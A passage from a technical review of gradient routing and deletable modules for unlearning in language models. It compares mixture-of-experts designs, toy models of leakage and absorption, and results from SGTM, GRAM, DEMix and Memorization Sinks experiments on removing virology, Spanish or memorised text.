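where $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $N$ the number of experts and $c$ the capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert has $128 \times 1.25 = 160$ slots. If the router sends 300 tokens to one expert, 140 of them overflow. Depending on the design, those tokens go to the next-best expert or skip the layer's experts entirely. Meanwhile the other seven experts have 1,120 slots for the remaining 724 tokens. If the overflow tokens skip the experts, at least 396 of those slots stay empty. If the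 other experts take them, 256 do.

A larger factor prevents overflow but leaves more slots empty. In an image-classification experiment, Kossmann and colleagues needed a factor of 7 to avoid dropping any examples. When they adjusted each expert's number of slots to match demand during training, they reached the same accuracy 1.4 times as fast. Newer software can avoid the cap. Li and colleagues found that this "dropless" routing gave a small but consistent improvement over capped routing, except with 1,024 experts, where the two performed about equally.

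The capacity factor limits how many tokens an expert may process and doesn't change the expert's size. An expert with 160 token slots has as many parameters as one with 320. The size of the deletable part, however, is measured in parameters, and gradient routing doesn't limit how many tokens pass through them. If the deletable part is too small, it still processes every forget token, but predicts some of them badly.

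The difference would matter if someone added a token cap to a deletable module. Unlabelled forget tokens over the cap would skip the module, so it could not reduce the error on them. The retained parameters would then receive the full gradient and learn the material. Dropping tokens would therefore undermine absorption, however large the module was.

### Absorption compared with collapse

Absorption and collapse both begin when one module gains an early advantage, which comes from chance in collapse and from labelled data in absorption. Learning then concentrates in that module. Developers of ordinary mixture-of-experts models try to prevent this concentration, but it is the goal of gradient routing, as long as it is limited to the forget data. Over-absorption would occur if the deletable part drew in everything.

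In a mixture of experts, the router stops the losing experts from learning by sending them no tokens, but gradient routing needs no router, and every parameter can update on unlabelled data. If absorption works as Cloud and colleagues propose, the retained parameters learn little because little error is left to correct.

Two training losses from the original work on mixtures of experts make this precise. Kossmann and colleagues describe them both. Let $O_i$ be the output of expert $i$, $g_i$ its weight and $\hat{y}$ the correct answer:

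$$L_{\text{joint}} = L\Big(\hat{y}, \sum_i g_i O_i\Big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i g_i \, L(\hat{y}, O_i)$$

The joint loss scores the combined prediction, so each expert's gradient depends on the other experts' predictions. The separate loss scores each expert's prediction on its own. Suppose the correct answer is 1, the deletable module outputs 0.9, the retained module outputs 0, and both have a weight of 1. The combined prediction is 0.9, so the retained module has an error of only 0.1 to learn from under the joint loss, compared with 1 under the separate loss.

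Absorption therefore needs a joint loss and a deletable module that is active when the network makes its prediction. Absorption also limits itself, because as the deletable parameters improve, the error shrinks for both the deletable and the retained parameters. Collapse lacks this limit, and the winning expert keeps gaining tokens. How large the module must be to reduce the error enough is a separate question about capacity.

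### Even loads and rare subjects

Applying a balancing loss to a deletable module would be harmful because the subjects that developers want to remove are rare. Virology made up 0.25% of the training tokens in Roland and colleagues' main GRAM experiment. If a router had to spread all the training tokens evenly over five experts, one of them meant for virology, the virology expert would receive 20% of the tokens, and at most one in 80 of those could be about virology.

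Adding experts helps isolate a subject less than one might expect. Kimi K2, a model that Pan and colleagues list, has 384 experts and uses eight of them for each token. If the load is spread evenly, each expert processes 8/384, or about 2.1%, of the tokens. Even if one expert received all the virology, about 88% of the tokens it processed would be on other subjects, and deleting it would also remove what it had learned about them.

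Deletable parameters in SGTM and GRAM already process a good deal of general text, but the training objective doesn't reward the model for using them this way, as a balancing loss would. Adding one would probably make deleting these parameters more harmful to the model's general performance. In Candocia and colleagues' deletion experiment, strongly balanced models could lose hardly any experts without performing much worse.

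Deletable modules can still have the problem that balancing was designed to solve. An expert that receives little data stays poorly trained, and so might a deletable module for a rare subject. A poorly trained module cannot do much to reduce the error on unlabelled forget data, and making it larger gives it no more data to learn from. GRAM reduces this class imbalance by oversampling the rare subjects, which trains their modules more often without requiring all modules to be used equally.

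### DEMix: assigning experts by label

One kind of mixture-of-experts model is much closer to gradient routing. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on documents from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. They replaced every MLP in the network with eight experts, one for each source and each as large as the original MLP. A document passed through only the expert for its source.

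The sources ranged in size from 0.7 billion words of news sentences to 25 billion words of Reddit comments. The researchers drew equal amounts of training data from each, so all the experts received the same load and training needed no balancing loss. They left the effect of unequal amounts, especially for rare subjects, to future work.

To test removal, they switched off one expert at a time and measured the model's perplexity on that expert's source. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a higher value means worse prediction. For comparison, they retrained the model with old books in place of that source.

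| Source | All experts on | Its expert switched off | Trained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Switching off a source's expert raised perplexity by 10.3 points on average, compared with 12.4 points for never training on that source. For web text, switching off the expert raised perplexity more than leaving out the data did. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that most learning specific to a source probably happens in its expert. They also warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee complete forgetting, because training on any source updates the shared attention layers and embeddings.

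Every document in that experiment had a label. Cloud and colleagues tested what happens when some labels are missing. They used the children's stories, where any story that mentioned trees or forests counted as forget data. They replaced each MLP with two experts of equal size, one for retain stories and one for forget stories. Unlabelled forget stories went to the retain expert. After training, they deleted the forget expert and measured how much the loss on forget stories rose.

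When the labels were complete, removing the forget expert, which was trained on forest stories, made the model worse at those stories, as intended. In every other setting, removing it made the model better at them. Cloud and colleagues attribute this "negative unlearning" to the amount of data each expert received. The training set had 400,000 stories, 20% of them about forests. If half of the forest stories were labeled, the forget expert would train on those 40,000, while the retain expert would train on the other 40,000 and the 320,000 stories that weren't about forests. Both experts would see the same number of forest stories, but the retain expert would see nine times as many stories overall.

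The forget expert also could not absorb anything from the unlabelled stories, because only one expert took part in each forward pass. With the two losses above, one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so the joint loss reduces to the active expert's loss. When the retain expert processed an unlabelled forest story, the forget expert could not reduce the retain expert's error. Expand, Route, Ablate instead keeps its new neurons active on every story. With incomplete labels, it removed more of the forest knowledge than filtering did, though it also somewhat reduced performance on other stories.

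If the original MLPs had the usual width of four times the model's 512 dimensions, the forget expert contained about 16.8 million parameters across the eight layers, some 50 times as many as the 0.33 million in the new neurons of Expand, Route, Ablate. Yet removing the forget expert failed where removing the new neurons worked. The two methods also differ in their masks and in the repair training after ablation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the module active. But it does show that a large deletable part doesn't guarantee clean removal when labels are missing.

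Cloud and colleagues also combined gradient routing with a mixture-of-experts model in which every expert is active. They wanted to train an agent to seek only the diamond square in a small grid that also contained a ghost square. The agent had one expert for each target, and a gating network blended their outputs at every step. In episodes where the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, the masks let only the matching expert update, and the gating network learned to favour that expert. In all other episodes, the whole network trained normally.

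When run on its diamond expert, the agent trained with labels for 5% of target squares did about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as many labels. This fits the idea that modules should work together during training. It is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the labels also trained the gating network and the task has little in common with language modelling.

### Does the size of an expert carry over?

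DEMix experts are large because each one replaces the whole MLP. Each of the eight experts must separately learn grammar and common words as well as its own subject. Most deletable modules don't have to do this. A GRAM module, for example, only has to supply what the core MLP lacks, so it can plausibly be much smaller.

Li and colleagues looked for the best expert size in ordinary mixtures with a learned router. With computation per token held constant, the best size depended mainly on the number of active parameters. In models with 50 million active parameters, the best experts were between a quarter and a half as wide as an ordinary MLP. In models with 300 million, they were an eighth as wide or less. These widths are not far from the 10% that Roland and colleagues chose for most GRAM modules, but they only weakly support that figure, because Li and colleagues judged expert size by the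 complete model's predictions and never deleted an expert to see what the model lost.

They also tried putting experts of two different sizes in the same layer, because they thought some functions might need more parameters than others. Performance fell between that of the nearest designs with equal-sized experts, so mixing sizes brought no benefit. This result may not apply to gradient routing, where the developer assigns each subject to a module in advance. In the models they tested, the router determined what each expert learned and could spread a difficult subject over several experts.

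## When the deletable part is too small

If the deletable part is too small, the retained parameters may learn the unwanted capability from forget data that the labeller missed, so that ablation does not remove it. Alternatively, the full model may never learn the capability well, even with its deletable part in place. A full model that is bad at virology is acceptable if the developer only wants to release the ablated model, but not if they also want to offer the full model to vetted virologists.

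Either problem can occur without the other. For instance, if many labels are missing, the full model may perform well on virology only because its retained parameters learned it.

### A toy model

A toy model shows why size might matter. It is only an illustration and leaves out most of what happens in a real network. Suppose that the network predicts a forget token correctly when its output is 1, and that the output is a sum of contributions from $n_R$ retained units and $n_F$ deletable units. Each unit has one weight, which starts at 0 and is its contribution to the output. Let $R$ be the total from the retained units and $F$ the total from the deletable ones. The loss is half the squared error:

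$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - R - F)^2$$

All the units contribute in the same way, so the gradient has the same size for every weight, namely the remaining error $e = 1 - R - F$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a weight moves by $\eta e$ each time it updates. The deletable units update on every forget example, but the retained units update only on the fraction $u$ that is unlabelled. The average changes per forget example are therefore

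$$\Delta F = \eta \, n_F \, e \qquad\qquad \Delta R = \eta \, u \, n_R \, e$$

Since both contain the same $e$, $R$ and $F$ grow in a fixed proportion. Learning stops when they add up to 1, and by then the retained part has learned this share of the target:

$$R = \frac{u \, n_R}{u \, n_R + n_F}$$

The table gives this share for a layer of 2,048 units.

| Deletable units | 1% unlabelled | 20% unlabelled | 50% unlabelled |
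|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 24% | 86% | 94% |
| 512 | 3% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 17% | 33% |

When a fifth of the forget data is unlabelled, the retained part learns 86% of the target with 64 deletable units, as in SGTM's bilingual model, and 37.5% with 512 units. Reducing this to 10% would take about 1,300 units, or 64% of the layer. Filtering does worse than a deletable part of any size, because a filtered model has only retained units, which eventually learn the whole target from the unlabelled examples.

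The second problem also occurs in the toy model. If every label is present, only the deletable units learn, and 64 units reduce the error 32 times more slowly than all 2,048 would, so the full model may still be bad at the task when training ends.

Real networks differ from this toy model in ways that could change the answer a lot. The toy units are all alike, whereas a real deletable unit can specialise and become strongly active on Spanish text. The gradient on a unit's outgoing weights is proportional to its activity, so a specialised unit learns faster from the next Spanish story, labelled or not. SGTM and GRAM also use a version of Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the steps are no longer proportional to the error. The toy model also has no retain data, whereas in SGTM, labelled retain examples train the retained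 parameters with the deletable ones switched off. This may overwrite some of the forget knowledge stored in the retained parameters.

The result is also in different units from leakage, which compares numbers of training tokens. A network can learn the most common patterns of a subject from very few tokens, so a retained part could have learned a large share of the target and still have low leakage.

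### Leakage in larger models

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in four sizes of their bilingual model. Smaller models had higher leakage at every undiscovered rate, which is the share of the Spanish left unlabelled. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 at rates of up to 40%. The rate was 20% in the run where the model learned as much from 144 million undiscovered tokens as it would have from 965,000 ordinary ones.

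Each layer kept 64 deletable units as the MLPs grew, so the deletable share of MLP units fell from 12.5% to 3.1%.

| Model | Layers | Units per MLP | Deletable share of MLP units | Deletable parameters | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8M | 6 | 512 | 12.5% | 0.11M | 3,989 |
| 18M | 6 | 1,024 | 6.3% | 0.25M | 9,204 |
| 34M | 8 | 1,536 | 4.2% | 0.54M | 17,484 |
| 64M | 12 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 1.18M | 33,120 |

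With 20% of the labels missing, the toy model's retained share would rise from 58% in the smallest of these models to 86% in the largest, but measured leakage fell as the models grew. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a small deletable share will be enough, and Shilov and colleagues take it as a sign that their method improves with scale.

But it doesn't show that a smaller deletable share is better, or even that the share is unimportant. The larger models were also wider and deeper, trained for longer, and had more deletable parameters in total. Any of these differences could have reduced leakage, perhaps by enough to hide some harm from the shrinking share. To isolate the effect of the share, someone would have to vary the number of deletable units in a model of fixed size.

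The definition of leakage also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because its denominator is the number of undiscovered tokens. The largest model trained for 8.3 times as many steps as the smallest, with the same batch size. If the retained parameters had learned the equivalent of the same number of Spanish tokens in both models, leakage would have fallen by a factor of 8.3 because of the longer training alone.

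In the toy model, leakage can fall even while the retained part learns more. An ordinary toy network's error shrinks exponentially, so if two networks learn at the same speed, reaching 86% of the target takes about 2.3 times as many forget tokens as reaching 58%. Dividing by 8.3 times as many undiscovered tokens would cut leakage by a factor of about 3.7. The measured trend therefore doesn't refute the toy model, but it does show that little Spanish leaked in the largest model in absolute terms, less than a million tokens' worth.

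### Gradient norms as evidence of absorption

If deletable units specialise, which they cannot do in the toy model, unlabelled forget data should update them more strongly than it updates other units. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a bilingual model they had trained with perfect labels. They ran test stories through it as unlabelled data, without masks, and computed the gradient for each story. For each set of parameters, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters. This relative gradient norm estimates how much a story would change each set relative to its current size.

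Spanish stories had larger relative gradients in the deletable parameters than in the retained ones, and English stories had the reverse. The deletable parameters also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. The absorption hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is more direct evidence than a low loss after ablation because it concerns the updates themselves.

The retained parameters fit the hypothesis less well. English data updated them only slightly more strongly than Spanish data did, yet they learned little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this apparent conflict and suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size.

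Dividing the gradient by the norm of the parameters also favours a small deletable part. Excluding the shared embedding table, this model has about 31 times as many retained parameters as deletable ones. If individual parameters have similar magnitudes, the norm of the retained parameters is five to six times that of the deletable ones. A Spanish story's relative gradient could then be twice as large in the deletable parameters as in the retained ones, even though its total gradient is larger in the retained ones.

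These gradients come from a finished model, whose deletable parameters had already specialised in Spanish, but leakage may happen mostly at the start of training, before they specialise. A small deletable part might take longer to specialise, but gradients from one model of one size cannot show whether it does.

### Loose masks in GRAM

GRAM provides another check on the toy model. Its auxiliary spread is the probability that a labelled domain batch updates the shared parameters. Such a batch affects those parameters just as an unlabelled one would, so auxiliary spread corresponds to $u$ even when every label is correct.

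Roland and colleagues varied the spread from 0 to 1 on children's stories without changing the size of the modules. The compute ratio on topics whose modules they had ablated rose from 0.69 to 0.89, so looser masks did leave more of a topic in the shared parameters. The ratio was 0.77 in their main experiment on these stories, which used a spread of 0.3. In the toy model, with a core of 1,856 units and modules of 192, the retained part would learn 74% of the target at a spread of 0.3 and 91% at a spread of 1. Most of the damage should therefore have happened by 0.3, but less than half of the measured rise in the compute ratio had happened by then. This comparison is rough because compute ratios are not proportional to knowledge.

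The gap is clearer in the 800-million-parameter model, which had a spread of 0.5 and modules one tenth as wide as the core. With those values, the shared part of the toy model would learn 83% of each domain. But when Roland and colleagues ablated the larger model's modules, it performed about as badly on the corresponding domains as models trained on filtered data.

GRAM's scaling study covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and kept each module at about 10% of the MLPs' size. In SGTM, by contrast, the deletable share of the MLPs had fallen to a quarter of its original value. GRAM's isolation still improved as the models grew. Its compute ratio on ablated domains fell and stayed close to that of filtering.

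The improvement may have little to do with the modules, because filtering, which has no modules, improved in the same way. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves on virology mostly by learning general language, which a filtered model also learns. On this account, a larger model goes on to learn virology itself, which a filtered model cannot. The forget ratio would then fall with scale regardless of the size of the modules.

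Together, the SGTM and GRAM studies suggest that larger models do not need a larger deletable share of their MLPs, at least up to the sizes tested. They don't show whether a much smaller share would have been enough in either study, or whether a larger one would have worked better. They also measured different things, since SGTM's leakage comes from missing labels, while every document in GRAM's scaling study had a label.

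Another GRAM experiment suggests that the amount of data can matter more than the size of a module. Roland and colleagues raised the number of modules from four to 20 but kept the total amount of text on the removable topics fixed, so each module had a fifth as much text to learn from and was five times as large relative to its data. Removal became slightly worse, with forget ratios rising within a range of about 0.65 to 0.74. The researchers attribute this to having less data to isolate each topic.

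### Missing labels and small modules

The strongest evidence that a small deletable part can work without full labels comes from the 400-million-parameter GRAM model trained with half its labels missing. Its modules were only 1.25% of the ordinary MLP's size, and its forget ratio was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. The ratio on general text was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering, so a general loss of ability explains little of the difference. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

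In the toy model, modules this small would hardly help. Well over half of the domain batches updated the core, either because they had no label or because of the auxiliary spread. With about 4,600 units in the core and 61 in a module, the core would learn 98% of each domain. The real core learned far less, so the number of units can't be the only factor that determines where the network learns a domain.

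Comparing GRAM with adapters helps explain the result. In the same experiment, Roland and colleagues fitted adapters to a frozen model, and the forget ratio was 0.85, the same as for filtering. The adapters did not exist while the model was learning from the unlabelled text, so they could not reduce the model's errors on it. GRAM's modules were active on that text from the start, as absorption requires.

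Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern with a deletable part of 1.85% of the model. Filtering quickly became less effective once the labeller missed a few Spanish stories, while SGTM declined more slowly. SGTM's advantage was especially large when the labeller caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, and it disappeared when the labeller caught all of it. However, SGTM did worse on English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

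Related concepts can gather in even smaller regions. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed a single token, " California", to one number in the vector that passes between its layers. After training, " California" was the token most closely associated with that number, followed by words such as Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. But they did not test removal on this model, and the rest of the network may have learned just as much about Texas.

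Cloud and colleagues did test removal in their virology model, where the deletable part held 0.28% of the parameters and only 20 tokens were routed. After ablation, repair training and brief retraining on two biology documents, the model's loss on hazardous biology was still 0.182 higher than before ablation. Excluding the 20 routed tokens, the increase was 0.171, so the effect extended well beyond those tokens. Loss on ordinary web text was only 0.032 higher. However, a 0.182 increase is far from complete removal, and they did not compare it with the result for a larger deletable part.

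### Interference and the size of the pool

Forgetting, as well as specialised units, may explain why the retained parameters learn less than the toy model suggests. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) propose in *Memorization Sinks* that these parameters also forget more. Their method removes word-for-word memory of documents that occur many times in the training data. In each MLP, some neurons are always active and the rest form a pool of "sinks". Each document's identifier selects a fixed random subset of the pool, and that subset is active whenever the document appears.

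The shared neurons can memorise the document because no gradient masks prevent it. But they also update on every other document, which partly overwrites what they memorised. The document's sinks are active on fewer other documents, so they retain more. As in absorption, the sinks' good predictions then shrink the gradients that would make the shared neurons memorise the document again.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 344-million-parameter model, with 100 children's stories repeated 128 times among 20,000 stories that appeared once. An ordinary model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. Deleting the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorised them, while the loss on new stories stayed close to that of ordinary training. In a separate run with a single repeated story, the ordinary model kept learning and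 forgetting the story, so its loss on that story rose and fell during training. The loss swung less in the model with sinks.

Interference can be added to the toy model. Suppose that training on other data erases a small fraction $\delta$ of what the retained units have learned at each step. The deletable units are active on only a fraction $p$ of that data, so they lose $p\delta$. Learning settles where gains equal losses:

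$$\eta \, u \, n_R \, e = \delta R \qquad\qquad \eta \, n_F \, e = p \, \delta F$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives the retained part's share of what the network has learned:

$$\frac{R}{R + F} = \frac{p \, u \, n_R}{p \, u \, n_R + n_F}$$

If other data activates all units equally, $p$ is 1 and the result is the same as before. When a fifth of the forget data is unlabelled and 64 of 2,048 units are deletable, the retained part holds 86% of the learned material if $p$ is 1, but only 38% if the deletable units are active on just a tenth of the other data. That is almost the same as with 512 deletable units when $p$ is 1. On this account, a developer could compensate for a small deletable part by using it less often on other text.

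This could explain part of GRAM's success. The virology module in the 800-million-parameter model is active on only about 5% of general batches, and using that rate in the toy model lowers the retained share from 83% to 20%. Interference explains much less when half the labels are missing, because every module is then active on all unlabelled text. The toy model's retained share would still be above 95% in that case, so GRAM's result probably depends on specialisation as well.

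*Memorization Sinks* gives only indirect evidence about the best pool size. In the experiments on children's stories, the pool was 30% of the MLP neurons. Ghosal and colleagues considered pools of 30% to 90% for these models, and of 5% to 50% for larger models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the pool size based on the loss on new text after deleting the sinks, rather than on how much memorised text remained, and they do not report how the removal of memorised text changed with pool size.

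Ghosal and colleagues varied the fraction of the pool that each document activates. A fraction of 0.3 worked best, and isolation broke down at 0.7. When the pool is 30% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, these fractions give each document about 370 and 860 neurons. Isolation was therefore worse when each document had more capacity. But activating more of the pool also means that more documents share each sink, and the researchers suspect that interference from this sharing caused the breakdown.

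Wrong identifiers had an effect similar to missing labels. The sinks still isolated a repeated document well when up to 10% of its appearances had a random identifier, but much less effectively at 50%.

The researchers also tried a strict form of gradient routing, in which repeated stories updated only the deletable neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. They tried making 5%, 10% and 30% of the neurons deletable. Even before deletion, the best version predicted new stories less well than an ordinary model. Their explanation is that some neurons need to learn from all the data, which this strict routing prevents no matter how many neurons are deletable.

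### When the full model never learns the capability

Strict masks can also make the full model bad at the subject that the deletable part is meant to hold. In SGTM's Wikipedia experiment, the full model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before ablation. A model trained without the articles labelled as biology had a penalty of 95%, so training on those articles had improved the SGTM model only slightly at biology.

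The 64 deletable units per layer may have been too few to learn biology. The toy model suggests instead that a small set of units learns slowly when all the others stay fixed. If so, more training on biology could help even without more units. The single figure of 85% fits both explanations.

Shilov and colleagues reduced the penalty to 30% in a run with 256 deletable units. The full model was also almost as good as an ordinary one at other subjects, with a 3% penalty on fields close to biology and a 1% gain on general knowledge. Removal was less thorough, however. The biology penalty after ablation was 88%, compared with 99% for the original design and 95% for filtering.

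The results cannot be attributed entirely to the larger deletable part, because this run also had looser masks and more labelled retain data. Looser masks alone should have both effects, since they let more of the network learn biology and leave more of that knowledge in place after ablation.

GRAM's experiments confirm that masks can make this kind of difference. When Roland and colleagues raised the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 and kept the modules the same size, the compute ratio on topics whose modules were switched on rose from 0.88 to 1.04. In a 200-million-parameter model, they raised the ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 by changing only how the training code combined gradients from different batches, so a full model that is bad at a subject may not need a larger module.

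The most direct test of size is in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), a follow-up to *Memorization Sinks*. The paper describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia, in which each of about 6 million articles has its own subset of sinks. This kind of model is called a NULL. To make it forget an article, an operator switches off that article's sinks and uses those of the most similar other article instead.

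The researchers measured knowledge with a truth ratio, which divides the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of plausible wrong answers, adjusted for length. A model counts as knowing a fact if the ratio is above 1. In experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, they varied the number of sinks active for each article from 50 to 250, and enlarged the pool of sinks in proportion so that the sinks for different articles overlapped no more than before.

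With 50 sinks, the average truth ratio for facts found in only one article was about 1, so the model was barely more likely to give right answers than wrong ones. With 250 sinks, the ratio was about 5.8. After the researchers switched off an article's sinks, the number of sinks had no consistent effect on the ratio. Having too few sinks therefore kept the full model from learning these facts well, but did not make what it learned harder to remove.

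In another test, Ghosal and colleagues kept the number of active sinks fixed and shrank the pool, so articles had more sinks in common. The full model learned less, and slightly more of what it learned leaked into the shared neurons. The leakage stayed small at every pool size, and its increase fits the interference account, because more articles overwrite each sink when the pool is smaller.

These results give more support to the worry that the full model never learns the capability than to the worry about leakage. But they cannot rule out leakage from missing labels, because every article had a correct identifier. The main NULLs model also has unusual proportions, with 8,000 sinks and only 500 shared neurons per layer, whereas the retained part is by far the larger in SGTM and GRAM. A fact from one article is also much narrower than a capability such as virology, which draws on thousands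 of documents and overlaps with the rest of biology.

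## When the deletable part takes in general abilities

Absorption works only if the deletable parameters are active on unlabelled text, so they usually also learn from a lot of ordinary text. Ablating them removes any general abilities they pick up.

Ablation can also hurt the network's performance without removing much ability. During training, later layers adapt to inputs that include the deletable units' output. When that output disappears, the network may predict badly even though the knowledge it needs is still in the retained parameters. Further training helps distinguish the two problems, because a network that only has to readjust should recover faster than one that has to relearn much of its grammar.

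In the toy model, the amount of general ability at risk depends only on size. If every unit updates on every example of a general task, all the weights grow equally, and the deletable part learns this share of the task:

$$\frac{n_F}{n_R + n_F}$$

In a layer of 2,048 units, 64 deletable units make up 3% and 1,024 make up 50%. Deleting a small part should therefore do little damage to general abilities, but experiments only partly support this.

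### Damage and repair in the virology model

The deletable part of Cloud and colleagues' virology model held only 0.28% of its parameters, yet deleting it badly damaged the model. The table shows the loss at each stage, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |
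| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |

Deletion raised perplexity on general web text from about 19 to 130, and 32 training steps on web text brought it back to 19. Those steps used about 4.2 million tokens, roughly 0.03% of the 13 billion in the original training run. The researchers then trained the model for up to 20 steps on two biology documents to see how easily the removed knowledge would return. By the end, 98% of the rise in perplexity on general text had been reversed, compared with 89% of the rise on biology.

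A model could hardly relearn general English from so little text. Most of the knowledge behind its general predictions was probably still in the retained parameters, which had come to depend on the deleted ones. The biology loss recovered less, which suggests that some biology had been confined to the deletable part. But the comparison favours general text, because the repair training used millions of tokens of it and only two biology documents.

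Repair training after ablation is also not always safe. Cloud and colleagues distinguish removing a capability, such as knowledge of virology, from removing a disposition, such as a tendency to cheat. Further training could change a model's dispositions again, so they suggest either doing none or using only carefully labelled data. When the aim is to remove a disposition, it is better to train the network from the start so that its general abilities don't depend on the deletable part.

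### Adding neurons without routing

Cloud and colleagues tested whether the extra neurons themselves caused the damage in their 28-million-parameter story model. They added the same 64 neurons to each of five layers, trained without routing, deleted the neurons and did the usual repair training. Deleting them had a negligible effect on the loss, which means added size alone did not cause the damage in the routed version. They report no such control for the virology model, so it is unclear how much of its damage came from routing.

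The loss on retain stories rose in proportion to the amount of data routed. The number of new neurons stayed the same, so the increase depended on the data rather than on the size of the deletable part.

The retain loss also fails to measure some of the damage. After ablation, one routed model continued a story about a girl named Lily with "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word is presumably "tree". Any story containing that word counts as forget data, so the retain stories used for testing could not reveal this gap, but a user who asked for a story about Lily would notice it.

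In *Memorization Sinks*, unlike in the virology model, deleting the pool of sinks, which made up 30% of the MLP neurons, did little harm to general performance. Ghosal and colleagues found that an ordinary model predicted new stories better when its training data included the repeated ones, so there was some general ability to lose. The deletion may have done little harm because the active sinks changed from document to document, so the shared neurons could not come to rely on any particular sink.

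Comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of size because they differ in too many other ways. But they do show that keeping the deletable share of parameters small doesn't guarantee safety, and that a large share isn't always harmful.

### The cost to nearby subjects

Removing a subject can also make a model worse at related subjects. Shilov and colleagues measured this in their Wikipedia experiment by testing the model on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on those three subjects. The table gives compute penalties, so a negative number means the model did better than one trained on everything.

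| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| SGTM after ablation | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM trained on the medicine and chemistry articles but lost much of the benefit, partly because knowledge of different subjects is entangled. Biology articles help a model predict medical ones, so the model trained with the weak filter also did worse on related subjects, even though the filter kept every article labelled as medicine.

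The weak filter's 7% penalty on related subjects probably understates this effect, because its model spent the freed training steps on other articles, which improved its general knowledge by 10%. Relative to general knowledge, the extra penalty on related subjects was 17 percentage points for the weak filter and 33 for SGTM. This rough adjustment suggests that entanglement accounts for about half of SGTM's extra penalty.

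Some medicine articles may have been mislabeled as biology. SGTM routed those articles to the deletable parameters and the weak filter discarded them, so neither method trained the retained parameters on them. Mislabeling can therefore explain little of the difference between the two methods.

The bilingual experiment is also evidence against label errors being the main cause. Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish that the labeller caught and the share of English that it wrongly flagged. SGTM's disadvantage on English, compared with filtering, was greatest when the labels were most accurate, although it probably shrank with worse labels partly because filtering then discarded more English.

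Absorption is a more likely explanation for the rest of the difference. Most medicine articles were unlabelled, so deletable parameters that had specialised in biology could absorb a passage about infection just as they absorb biology that the labeller missed. Whether the result counts as damage depends on the purpose, since predicting a medical article partly relies on biology that the developer wanted to remove.

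The penalty to general knowledge was much smaller, at 5%. The retained parameters did not update on the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. If those articles are about as useful for general knowledge as any others, missing them could account for most of the penalty. In that case, over-absorption would explain little of it, even though the deletable parameters updated on about 90% of the training tokens.

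None of these comparisons varied only the size of the deletable part. Versions of SGTM with looser gradient masks had the same 64 units and one head per layer but finished with a lower loss on both related and general subjects, so size was not the only factor. A smaller deletable part might absorb less medicine, but it might also absorb less of the biology that the labeller missed.

Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they targeted articles on military topics instead of biology. SGTM finished with a higher loss on the remaining subjects than either filter, but it removed more military knowledge at any given level of performance on those subjects.

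### Training with the deletable part switched off

The most direct way to prevent the network from depending on the deletable parameters is to train it without them some of the time. SGTM does this on labelled retain data, which made up only 10% of the non-biology articles in the Wikipedia experiment.

The toy model shows why a small fraction might be enough. Suppose that the deletable units are off on a fraction $q$ of general examples. On those examples the error is $1 - R$, and only the retained units update. On the others the error is $1 - R - F$, and all units update. The average changes are

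$$\Delta R = \eta \, n_R \big[ q(1 - R) + (1 - q)(1 - R - F) \big]$$

$$\Delta F = \eta \, n_F (1 - q)(1 - R - F)$$

If $q$ is between 0 and 1, both changes are zero only when $R = 1$ and $F = 0$, so the retained part eventually learns the whole task, however large the deletable part is. Examples with the deletable units off keep raising $R$. When the units are on again, the total output exceeds 1, and the correction lowers $F$.

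The deletable part can take a long time to lose its general ability. If half the units are deletable and $q$ is 0.1, it loses this ability about 38 times more slowly than the network first learns the task. A large deletable part could therefore still have some general ability when training ends.

GRAM provides a test, because its core robustness setting controls how often general batches also switch on a random module. Roland and colleagues varied it on children's stories while keeping the other routing setting fixed:

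- At 0, the modules never trained on general stories. The compute ratio on those stories was 0.98 with all modules deleted, but only 0.87 with one module on.
- Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 in both cases.
- At 1, every general batch switched on a module, and the ratio after deleting them all fell to 0.79.

Even at 0.8, a fifth of the general batches ran without a module, which prevented most of the damage. The sharp fall came only when the core never trained on general stories without a module, as the toy model would predict.

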